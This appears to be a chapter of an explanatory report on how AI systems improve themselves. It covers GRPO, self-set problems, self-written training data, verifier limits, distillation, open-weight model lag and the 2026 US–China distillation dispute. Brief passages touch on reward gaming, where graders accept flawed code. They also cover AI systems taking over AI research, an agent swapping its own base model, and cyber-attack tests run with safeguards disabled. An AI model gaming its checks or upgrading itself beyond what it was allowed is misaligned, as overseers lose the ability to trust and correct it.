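Rejection sampling gives every right answer the same weight and learns nothing from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses both. The most common algorithm is GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the model makes a group of G attempts, and each attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

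Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Aᵢ is the advantage of the attempt. A positive advantage makes the attempt's text more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. With eight attempts, the advantages are as follows.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
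| 0 or 8 | none | none |

A rare success or a rare mistake is therefore weighted heavily. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so GRPO also gets no direct signal from problems the model never solves.

The training objective limits how far each update can go. For each token, GRPO maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·D

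where ρ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip removes any incentive to move ρ far beyond the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in a single update. D measures how much the model has diverged from a reference version, and β sets the penalty for that. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory.

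*DeepSeekMath* expresses rejection sampling and GRPO with one formula, which multiplies each attempt's gradient by a weight. Rejection sampling uses a weight of 1 or 0, while GRPO uses graded weights that can be positive or negative. In experiments with a small model, sampling attempts from the current model worked better than sampling them all from the starting model, and graded weights improved the results further. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO raised its score from 82.9% to 88.2% on grade-school mathematics and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems. That run scored attempts with a trained reward model, while many later systems check the answer instead. Standard libraries now include GRPO, so a system can run it without implementing it.

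### Models that set their own problems

GRPO needs a supply of questions, usually with answers that somebody has worked out. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one model to both set the problems and solve them, and a Python interpreter to check its work. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one part missing. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples and also works on hidden ones.

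To set a problem of the first type, the model looks at a few of its earlier problems and writes a new program and input. The system runs the program twice. If the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs, the system rejects it. Otherwise, the system records the output as the correct answer. Because running the program produces the answer, the model can set problems it can't yet solve.

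The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. If s is the share of its own attempts that solve a problem, the reward for setting it is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 otherwise

A problem solved in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875, one solved in seven of the eight earns 0.125, and one never solved earns nothing. This favors the hardest problems the model can sometimes solve. The process started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The table gives average scores, in percent, on standard programming and mathematics tests before and after training.

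| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The gains in mathematics are striking because the models practiced only on programs. The 7-billion-parameter coder finished 1.8 points ahead of the best comparable model trained on human-collected questions. But the coder models started out weak in mathematics for their family. Qwen's ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size and generation scored 37.0 on the same tests, so some of the improvement probably came from ability the coder models had already gained in pretraining. Llama gained less from its own problems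 than from human-written ones, which raised its average to 20.5. Llama also occasionally wrote disturbing chains of thought during training, which Zhao and colleagues cite as a reason for more safety work.

"Zero data" in the paper's title refers to the reinforcement learning stage. The models had already learned Python and a lot of mathematics in pretraining. The larger Qwen models gained more than the smaller one.

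### Models that write their own study material

Solving puzzles improves a skill, but it can't teach a model facts it has never seen. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to turn new material into text it could learn from. They call the method SEAL and each piece of generated text a self-edit.

SEAL has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a list of things that follow from it (a "self-edit"), and is fine-tuned on the list. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the score on those questions is the reward for writing the list. Training with GRPO and PPO was unstable, so SEAL uses filtering instead and trains the model on the self-edits that helped most. This is STaR's method with a different test, since a self-edit passes if training on it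 improves the model's answers.

After training on its self-edits, the model correctly answered 47.0% of questions from memory about passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages themselves. The self-edits also worked better than study material written by GPT-4.1, presumably because the reward had adapted them to the model learning from them.

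In a second experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was given visual puzzles from ARC, each with a few solved examples. Its self-edits specified how to create variations of the examples, such as rotations, and set the learning rate and the length of training. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. The result is weak evidence about puzzles in general, because the test had only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. It is a small example of a model learning by trial which settings suit a fine-tuning run.

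A self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the scaffold. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, explains that both projects limit self-edits to training data and settings for a fixed training procedure, because arbitrary self-edits are hard to construct and evaluate.

### What limits the loop

Filtering improves a model only if the checker can tell good attempts from bad ones. Suppose it accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. The odds that an accepted answer is right are then

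odds after filtering = (a/b) × odds before filtering

If a is 90%, b is 10% and the model is right 20% of the time, the odds go from 1:4 to 9:4, and 69% of the accepted answers are right. If the next model were right at that rate, a second round would raise the odds to 81:4, or 95%. If a equals b, the share of right answers stays the same however often the loop runs. Researchers call the difference between how well a model can check answers and how well it can produce them the generation-verification gap. This gap limits how far a model can improve by checking its own answers.

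The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the checker makes new mistakes every round, while real checkers tend to repeat the same ones. Suppose the checker rejects most wrong answers, but 8% of the model's output is wrong answers that always pass. The first round then gives 20/(20 + 8), or 71% right. Later rounds don't improve on that and only make the model more consistent, including in the errors the checker misses.

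Zweiger and colleagues note that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Some methods therefore reward a model for being confident or for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, but they think all such methods are limited by how well the model can already judge answers. In the contest-programming experiment by Yang, Li and colleagues, models gained from choosing among their own programs once they had a fallback, but they gained about twice as much from running the example tests.

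The problem already existed in the early 1980s, when a program called EURISKO invented and modified its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

If a system skips the check and trains on everything it produces, its output loses variety with each generation, which is known as model collapse. Suppose 1% of a model's solutions use an unusual method. A sample of 100 solutions has a 37% chance of containing none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a model trained only on that sample may stop using the method. Later models trained on its output would then have no examples to learn the method from. Errors also accumulate, because each model is trained on the previous model's mistakes as if they were correct.

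Fresh data from people or the world counteracts this. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, observes that purely synthetic data often works less well than a mix that includes human-written data. Filtering for correctness removes errors but doesn't protect variety, because common and rare methods pass equally well, so the common ones still supply most of the training examples. Retraining from the original model each round, as STaR does, is a partial safeguard.

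Good checkers are also scarce. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards as confined to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can recognize success. No program can reliably judge a legal argument or a choice of research topic in this way. Even in software, code that passes its tests may not be good enough to use. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

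### Whether the training adds abilities

Most of the scores above come from single attempts, so they don't show whether training elicited abilities the model already had or added new ones. Researchers have argued about this for reinforcement learning since at least *DeepSeekMath*, which found that training improved majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The model gave right answers more often but solved no more problems than before when given many attempts.

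In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this more widely, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the original models overtook them as k grew to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at k = 128. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training while pass@256 steadily fell.

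Lucky guesses could explain some of this, so the researchers read the original models' reasoning on the hardest questions they had answered. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school questions and for 5 of 6 questions from AIME, a difficult math competition. They saw the same crossover in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but reduces the range of problems it can solve. By contrast, a model trained on the output of a stronger one stayed ahead of its original version at every k.

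Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reproduced the crossover but interpreted it differently. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge the reasoning several times. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model still did better than the model it was trained from on the 2024 and 2025 AIME questions, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

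They also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let c be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ
flawed reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β, training favors sound reasoning on the practice problems. With c = 30%, α = 90% and β = 20%, the advantages are about +1.0 and −0.4. The formula doesn't guarantee that the improvement extends to new problems, or that the model can solve problems it never solved before.

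The experiment's main weakness is that it relied on one pair of models and an imperfect judge. Lucky guesses also can't explain the crossover Yue and colleagues found in programming. But Wen and colleagues cite a contrary programming result, in which a model called AceReason-Nemotron kept its lead over the original model on recent contest problems even with large numbers of attempts.

Results may differ when models can use tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and trained two versions on the same 200 questions, one by reinforcement learning from its own attempts and the other by imitating expert searches. The table shows how many of 100 test questions of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts.

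| Type of question | Original model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without the tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Neither version had trained on mathematics, so the first row is mainly a control. On the dependent searches, reinforcement learning gained five questions and lost one. The gap widened as the number of attempts grew, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw. But if the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur 22% of the time. The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence, because the model that learned from its own attempts solved nine questions that the imitator missed, and missed one that the imitator solved.

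Zhai and colleagues think the training mostly shifted the model toward search strategies it already had, and improved how it combined what it found. That sounds like elicitation, but elicitation can still let a model solve more questions, as this one did. Suppose a task has eight steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 15,000 attempts (0.3⁸), so it would probably fail 1,000 times in a row. If training raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the model completes the task 17% of the time and would probably succeed within ten attempts. Training that only makes a model more reliable at steps it could already do can therefore bring a task within a realistic budget.

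This effect is weaker on short problems, where the loss of variety may outweigh it. The pretraining data and the way training effort is divided among problems probably matter too. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning carried a skill over to a new context only if pretraining had included at least a little material from that context. Research summarized in *Elicitation or Expansion?* finds that ordinary reinforcement learning helps most on problems a model is already fairly good at, and that adjusting the sampling can improve learning on the hard ones.

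An experiment could settle this by using problems newer than the model's training data, and a proof checker or very thorough tests, so that memorized answers and lucky guesses don't inflate the scores. It would vary the number of dependent steps while keeping the model and training method the same. If the arithmetic above is the right explanation, the original model should catch up with the trained one on short problems and fall further behind as the number of steps grows.

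### Data shortages and AI-driven progress

Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster without needing much more hardware. The limits of self-generated data matter to this forecast because a common objection is that training data couldn't keep up. Forethought concludes that data shortages would slow such an explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

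Forethought distinguishes between the quantity of training data, its quality, and its coverage, meaning the range of skills it demonstrates. It considers quantity the least important, because progress in software largely consists of getting the same capability from less data and computing power. Quality is a bigger problem. Developers have so far improved their data by filtering human work or paying experts for demonstrations, but once AI systems surpass the experts, they will have to create better examples than any that exist, by thinking for longer or building harder tasks with reliable checks. Coverage is also a problem, because current models understand today's methods partly from the millions of pages people have written about them, and a method that an AI invented last week would have no such literature.

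Forethought accepts that both problems would slow progress, but expects them to lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Suppose successive generations would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 1.5 times as long, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. The argument depends on that multiplier staying constant. If it doubled with each generation, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, every generation would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought argues that the generation-verification gap will persist, meaning that difficult work will remain easier to check than to do, but this is uncertain. It also says that a shortage of computing power, as distinct from data, could well prevent an explosion.

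Reed objects that skill at most tasks comes only from practice, and that AI companies can't give their systems that practice inside a data center. The internet contains enormous amounts of code, which is the product of programming, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. No archive records, step by step, how people negotiate a ceasefire or raise money for a company. Simulations don't solve this, in his view, because their designers would have to know in advance how customers, voters or opponents will react. A system that improved itself against its own tests would get better at those tests, but not necessarily at the real tasks. He therefore expects broad superintelligence to require long and costly use of AI throughout the economy.

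Forethought answers that the explosion would produce a better learning algorithm, and that learning algorithms transfer well even when trained models don't. The algorithm behind AlphaZero, for example, mastered both chess and Go. A system that learned as efficiently as a person does could pick up most jobs from a few months of real-world data. Reed doubts that researchers could recognize such an algorithm without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

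The experiments with self-generated data support parts of both positions. Practice on programs greatly improved the Qwen models at mathematics, so skills can transfer between fields, but both of these fields have exact answers. SEAL taught a model new facts, but the passages and test questions came from outside. The two sides disagree less about AI research, where a lab can run experiments and measure the results. Forethought's answer also assumes an AI that can invent new learning algorithms, while STaR, Absolute Zero and SEAL all use a learning algorithm that people designed and don't change it.

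## Taking capability from another model: distillation and open weights

A model that trains on its own attempts learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Distillation lets the model, called the student, learn from a stronger model, called the teacher. Distillation has two forms, which need very different access to the teacher.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained small networks to copy the probabilities that a larger network gave to every possible answer. The probabilities of the wrong answers contain information that the correct label alone leaves out. For example, a network that sorts photographs might give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of showing a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of it showing a carrot.

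A network turns its raw scores zᵢ, called logits, into probabilities qᵢ with the formula

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1, and raising it evens out the probabilities. Suppose the teacher's logits are 10 for a BMW, 4 for a garbage truck and 0 for a carrot.

| | T = 1 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | 99.75% | 69.6% |
| Garbage truck | 0.25% | 21.0% |
| Carrot | 0.005% | 9.4% |

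At a temperature of 1, the two wrong answers are too improbable to have much effect on training. At 5, the student has to learn that the picture looks more like a truck than a carrot. The student minimizes

L = λ · T² · H(p, q) + (1 − λ) · H(y, q′), where H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, q′ is the student's probabilities at temperature 1, and y is the correct answer. The first term pulls the student toward the teacher and the second pulls it toward the correct answer. λ sets the balance between them, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much smaller weight on the second term. Raising the temperature shrinks the first term's effect on the student's parameters by a factor of about T², so multiplying that term by T² compensates.

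On a test of handwritten digits, a large network (the teacher) made 67 errors and a small one (the student) made 146. When the student also learned to match the teacher's probabilities, it made 74. In a further experiment, the student's training examples contained no 3s. It still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test after a single number, its built-in bias against answering 3, was corrected. It had learned to recognize them from the small probabilities of being a 3 that the teacher gave to other digits.

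For a language model, the possible answers are tokens, so the student needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. The method is simplest if both models divide text into the same tokens. Anyone with the teacher's weights can compute all the teacher's probabilities, but a closed service usually returns only text, or at most the probabilities of the few most likely tokens.

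### Training on written answers

The second form of distillation needs only an ordinary account. The developer sends the teacher questions, saves the answers, and fine-tunes the student on them with the usual loss:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question and yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer. If the teacher picks its tokens at random according to its probabilities p, the average of −log q is exactly H(p, q) at a temperature of 1. Written answers therefore carry the same information in the long run, but much more slowly. In the example above, "garbage truck" would turn up about once in 400 answers, whereas the probabilities reveal it immediately.

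The best-known teacher of this kind is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning with GRPO, using rewards only for correct answers in the right format, raised an early version's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then distilled the finished model into several smaller ones, which outperformed the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

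In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed how little data distillation can take. They collected about 59,000 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen models could already answer, then picked 1,000 that covered 50 subjects and favored long chains of reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours. By comparison, the main training run for SmolLM3, a model a tenth of the size, took 276,480 GPU-hours.

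They also made the model think for longer. Whenever it was about to end its reasoning, the program suppressed the end marker and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to catch a mistake. This raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, but the benefit had levelled off by the sixth "Wait". The table compares s1 with three other students of about 32 billion parameters. The Qwen model behind s1 scored 26.7% before this fine-tuning.

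| Student | Teacher | Training examples | Student on AIME 2024 | Teacher on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B | 17,000 | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek's own student | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 79.8% |

Every student scored below its teacher, although s1 was only one problem behind on a test of 30. The last two students shared a teacher, and the one trained on 47 times as much data solved roughly three more problems. Training s1 on 1,000 random examples gave far worse results than training it on the 1,000 selected ones, and using all 59,000 brought no substantial improvement over the selected set.

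*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result as evidence that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights. That is plausible, since 1,000 examples can't teach much mathematics and a grader judged only 53.6% of their solutions correct. The student seems to have learned habits such as checking its steps and starting again, and applied them to mathematics it already knew. But distillation can also do more than bring out existing ability, since the distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested outperformed its original version at every number of attempts.

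Later projects distilled more specialized skills. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for a report published as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one paper from February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents on a programming problem, then trained a smaller model on those plans to do the coordinating. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

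The strongest model linked to distillation in 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, is much larger. It came out in July, and US officials allege that Moonshot trained it partly on answers from Claude Fable 5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that when Moonshot published the weights, Kimi K3 matched a score that a closed model had first reached 95 days earlier. A model linked to distillation can therefore come close to the frontier, though this comparison doesn't show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude Fable 5.

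### What students fail to inherit

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT mostly copied its style. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that student models trained on ChatGPT's answers impressed human raters because they wrote fluent, confident and well-organized text, but did no better on standard benchmarks than the models they started from. Students trained on a broad mixture of answers did no better, or did worse, on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers made their style more similar to ChatGPT's. The students also inherited some of ChatGPT's caution and wrote less toxic text than the original models.

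Results from the reasoning models of 2025 overturned part of this finding. A student can improve greatly on problems with exact answers if it starts from a good base model and trains on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. Facts are harder to pass on this way. One sign is that the distilled 32-billion-parameter model closed 86% of the gap between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1 on AIME, but only 58% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that depend more on knowledge. A chain of reasoning shows how to use facts the student has already learned, but the student can learn a missing fact only if the training text contains it.

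Student models also can't learn from answers that the teacher's owner blocks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3's ability to attack computer systems. One of their tests was ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results alongside those of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model.

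| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ExploitBench | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 flaws | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average progress in a 32-step network attack | 28.5 steps | 17 steps | 11 steps |

The testers switched off the US models' safeguards, which customers can't do. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 learned general knowledge, programming and agent work from Claude's answers, but few attack techniques, because Anthropic's classifiers block requests for them. If so, filtering a teacher model's answers also limits what its students can learn. But the evidence is circumstantial. Moonshot may have given Kimi K3 less practice at hacking. The model also still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

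### A model as its own teacher

A model can also be its own teacher. Models often do better with a compute-heavy scaffold than when they answer directly, so in self-distillation, developers train the model to produce the scaffolded result without the scaffold. Unlike training on a model's own filtered answers, this can teach the model results that no single attempt would have reached. If the scaffold includes web search, the training can also add facts that the weights lacked.

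Hinton and colleagues tested a closely related idea in 2015. They trained ten speech-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and averaged their predictions. The averaged predictions were correct for 61.1% of short slices of sound, compared with 58.9% for a single network of the same design. One network trained to match the average reached 60.8%, so it kept more than 80% of the gain while needing a tenth of the computation to run.

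Game-playing systems turned this into a cycle. In AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, a neural network suggested promising moves and a tree search looked ahead to find better ones. The network then trained to predict the moves the search selected and who would win. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. Expert iteration follows the same pattern.

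Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a similar cycle for questions that have no rules or final score. In his scheme, iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into parts and gives them to copies of a model. The model trains to imitate the combined answer, and the person then works with copies of the improved model:

Mₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(Mₙ))

Christiano's aim was safety, so a person directs the work that each new model imitates. But the formula also fits an agent that uses its own scaffold as the amplifier, with no person involved.

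Each half of the cycle can fail. Amplification has to produce better answers than the model gives alone. A language model often needs tests or some other outside check for this, whereas Go has exact rules and a clear winner. The student must then do in one pass what the scaffold did in many. The small Qwen model that Gai and colleagues trained this way scored lower on its own than with the scaffold, and only a larger student matched the scaffolded score. Repeating the cycle with a model of fixed size may therefore bring smaller and smaller gains.

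### Switching to a stronger open model

An agent can also gain capability without training by replacing its base model with a stronger one released by another developer. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, θₜ₊₁ = θ′ and Σₜ₊₁ = Σₜ, where θ′ is the new model's weights. For a model on a hosted service, this can mean changing one line in a settings file. Companies already build products this way. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* mentions that Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its own coding model by fine-tuning a Chinese open-weight model.

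Running the largest open models on one's own hardware is harder. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article about a September 2026 Mozilla report. Mozilla's setup for running the model lists at least 64 accelerator chips. On a general index, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the best open model overall, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below it. An agent confined to one machine would therefore gain much less from switching models than one that can rent a cluster or call a hosted service.

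Licenses may also restrict the switch. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on a study by the analyst firm RedMonk, reports that Moonshot set stricter license terms for Kimi K3 than for Kimi K2. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model under a permissive license, but limits commercial use of its 2.4-trillion-parameter version.

How much an agent could gain depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka measures this gap by taking an open model's score on a broad index and finding when a closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

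Other estimates of the lag vary with the test. The research group Epoch AI calculated an average lag from January to May 2026 on its broad index, and its *Open-weight models* lists a later result on furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked at computer security. *How far behind are open models?* compared benchmarks with public questions to benchmarks with private ones.

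| What was measured | Source | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Broad index, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| Broad index, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | 4.4 months |
| Computer security, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | Epoch AI | about 7 months |
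| Government tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, in The Decoder | about 8 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that public benchmarks overstate the ability of open models, perhaps because developers tune their models to those tests. In practical work, open models therefore probably lag by more than three months. Some of the sources also have an interest in the result. Mozilla's chief technology officer described its report as partly advocacy for open models, and CAISI is a US government body judging Chinese competitors. The comparisons also leave out the stronger models that the leading companies haven't released.

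An agent built on a small or old model could improve a lot by switching to the best open-weight model, and could improve again with each new release, but the switch would make an agent worse if it already runs on the best closed model.

### Limits on copying

Imitation has a similar ceiling. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that Chinese companies distill American models and "can never get ahead of us" (Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). He is broadly right about imitation alone, since a student can learn little from a teacher's answers that the teacher can't already do. But a student can learn from several teachers with different strengths, and can go on to reinforcement learning once it has caught up. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly argues that a model that only imitates people's reasoning can't discover better ways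 to reason, so DeepSeek let an early version learn from its own attempts.

Contracts are another obstacle. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. @IT reports that companies object to distillation as a breach of these terms rather than of copyright, because the law on copyright in models is unsettled. A system can avoid the problem by learning from a permissively licensed teacher, or by self-distillation if it owns its model or has a license that allows further training.

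A company has to detect copying before it can enforce its terms. In a joint advisory from 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and similar activity across several providers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, to make the data less valuable.

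These measures work best against large campaigns. A project the size of s1 needs about 59,000 answers, and fewer if its developers choose the questions in advance. In another case Reuters found, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Someone who spreads a few thousand questions over several weeks would look much like any other customer. Altering the answers may not help much either, since s1 improved even though almost half of its training solutions were wrong. Deliberate errors could do more harm than ordinary ones, but the agencies say the companies they accuse already check answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

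### The 2026 dispute over industrial distillation

The advisory, published on September 8, 2026, names six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse them of extracting billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and say the Chinese government probably knew. According to the agencies, the companies evaded regional restrictions through a gray market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched routes whenever a provider blocked them. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

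The advisory gives few details that outsiders can check, and one of them conflicts with public release dates. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Epoch AI says came out in August and September 2025, long after the first version of R1. DeepSeek released further versions of V3 later that year, so the agencies may only have been careless about the dates.

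China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the next day, saying they had no basis in fact or law. Its statement, translated in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, describes distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide. The ministry accuses Washington of a double standard, because American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures if the United States uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been slightly more conciliatory at talks in Chengdu in July. According to a US official quoted by Reuters, they defended distillation as standard practice and made no commitments, but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft.

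The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. The same official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The public evidence can't show how much distillation contributes. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much training compute as GPT-5 and scored almost as high less than six months later, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Training on another model's answers would help explain the lower compute, but so would better methods. A proper test would train the same base model with and without the answers from American models.

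Kimi K3 fits the more modest view better. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi argues that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to the model's capability but accounts for nowhere near all of it. With 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 was the largest open model up to then, and its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the trend for Chinese models. thezvi also thinks its pretraining is further behind the frontier than its post-training. The dates also support the modest view. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and government testers were publishing results for Kimi K3 by July 23. Fable's answers could have improved the last stages of Kimi K3's training, but Moonshot had probably done most of the pretraining before those answers existed.

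## Fine-tuning with standard libraries and hosted services, and how well AI agents do it

Self-made training data and distillation both end with fine-tuning a model on a set of examples. Standard software now does most of the engineering for this, and several companies rent out the machines along with the software. AI agents can carry out the whole process without human help, and a public benchmark launched in 2026 measures how well they do it.

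### What a library does and what it leaves open

Fine-tuning uses the same basic cycle as pretraining, in which a program adjusts the model's weights slightly after each batch of text. Libraries such as Hugging Face's TRL contain tested code for this cycle, as well as code for loading the model, splitting the text into tokens, dividing the work among multiple GPUs, and saving copies of the model during training. A user who has a file of examples can start a run with a few dozen lines of code.

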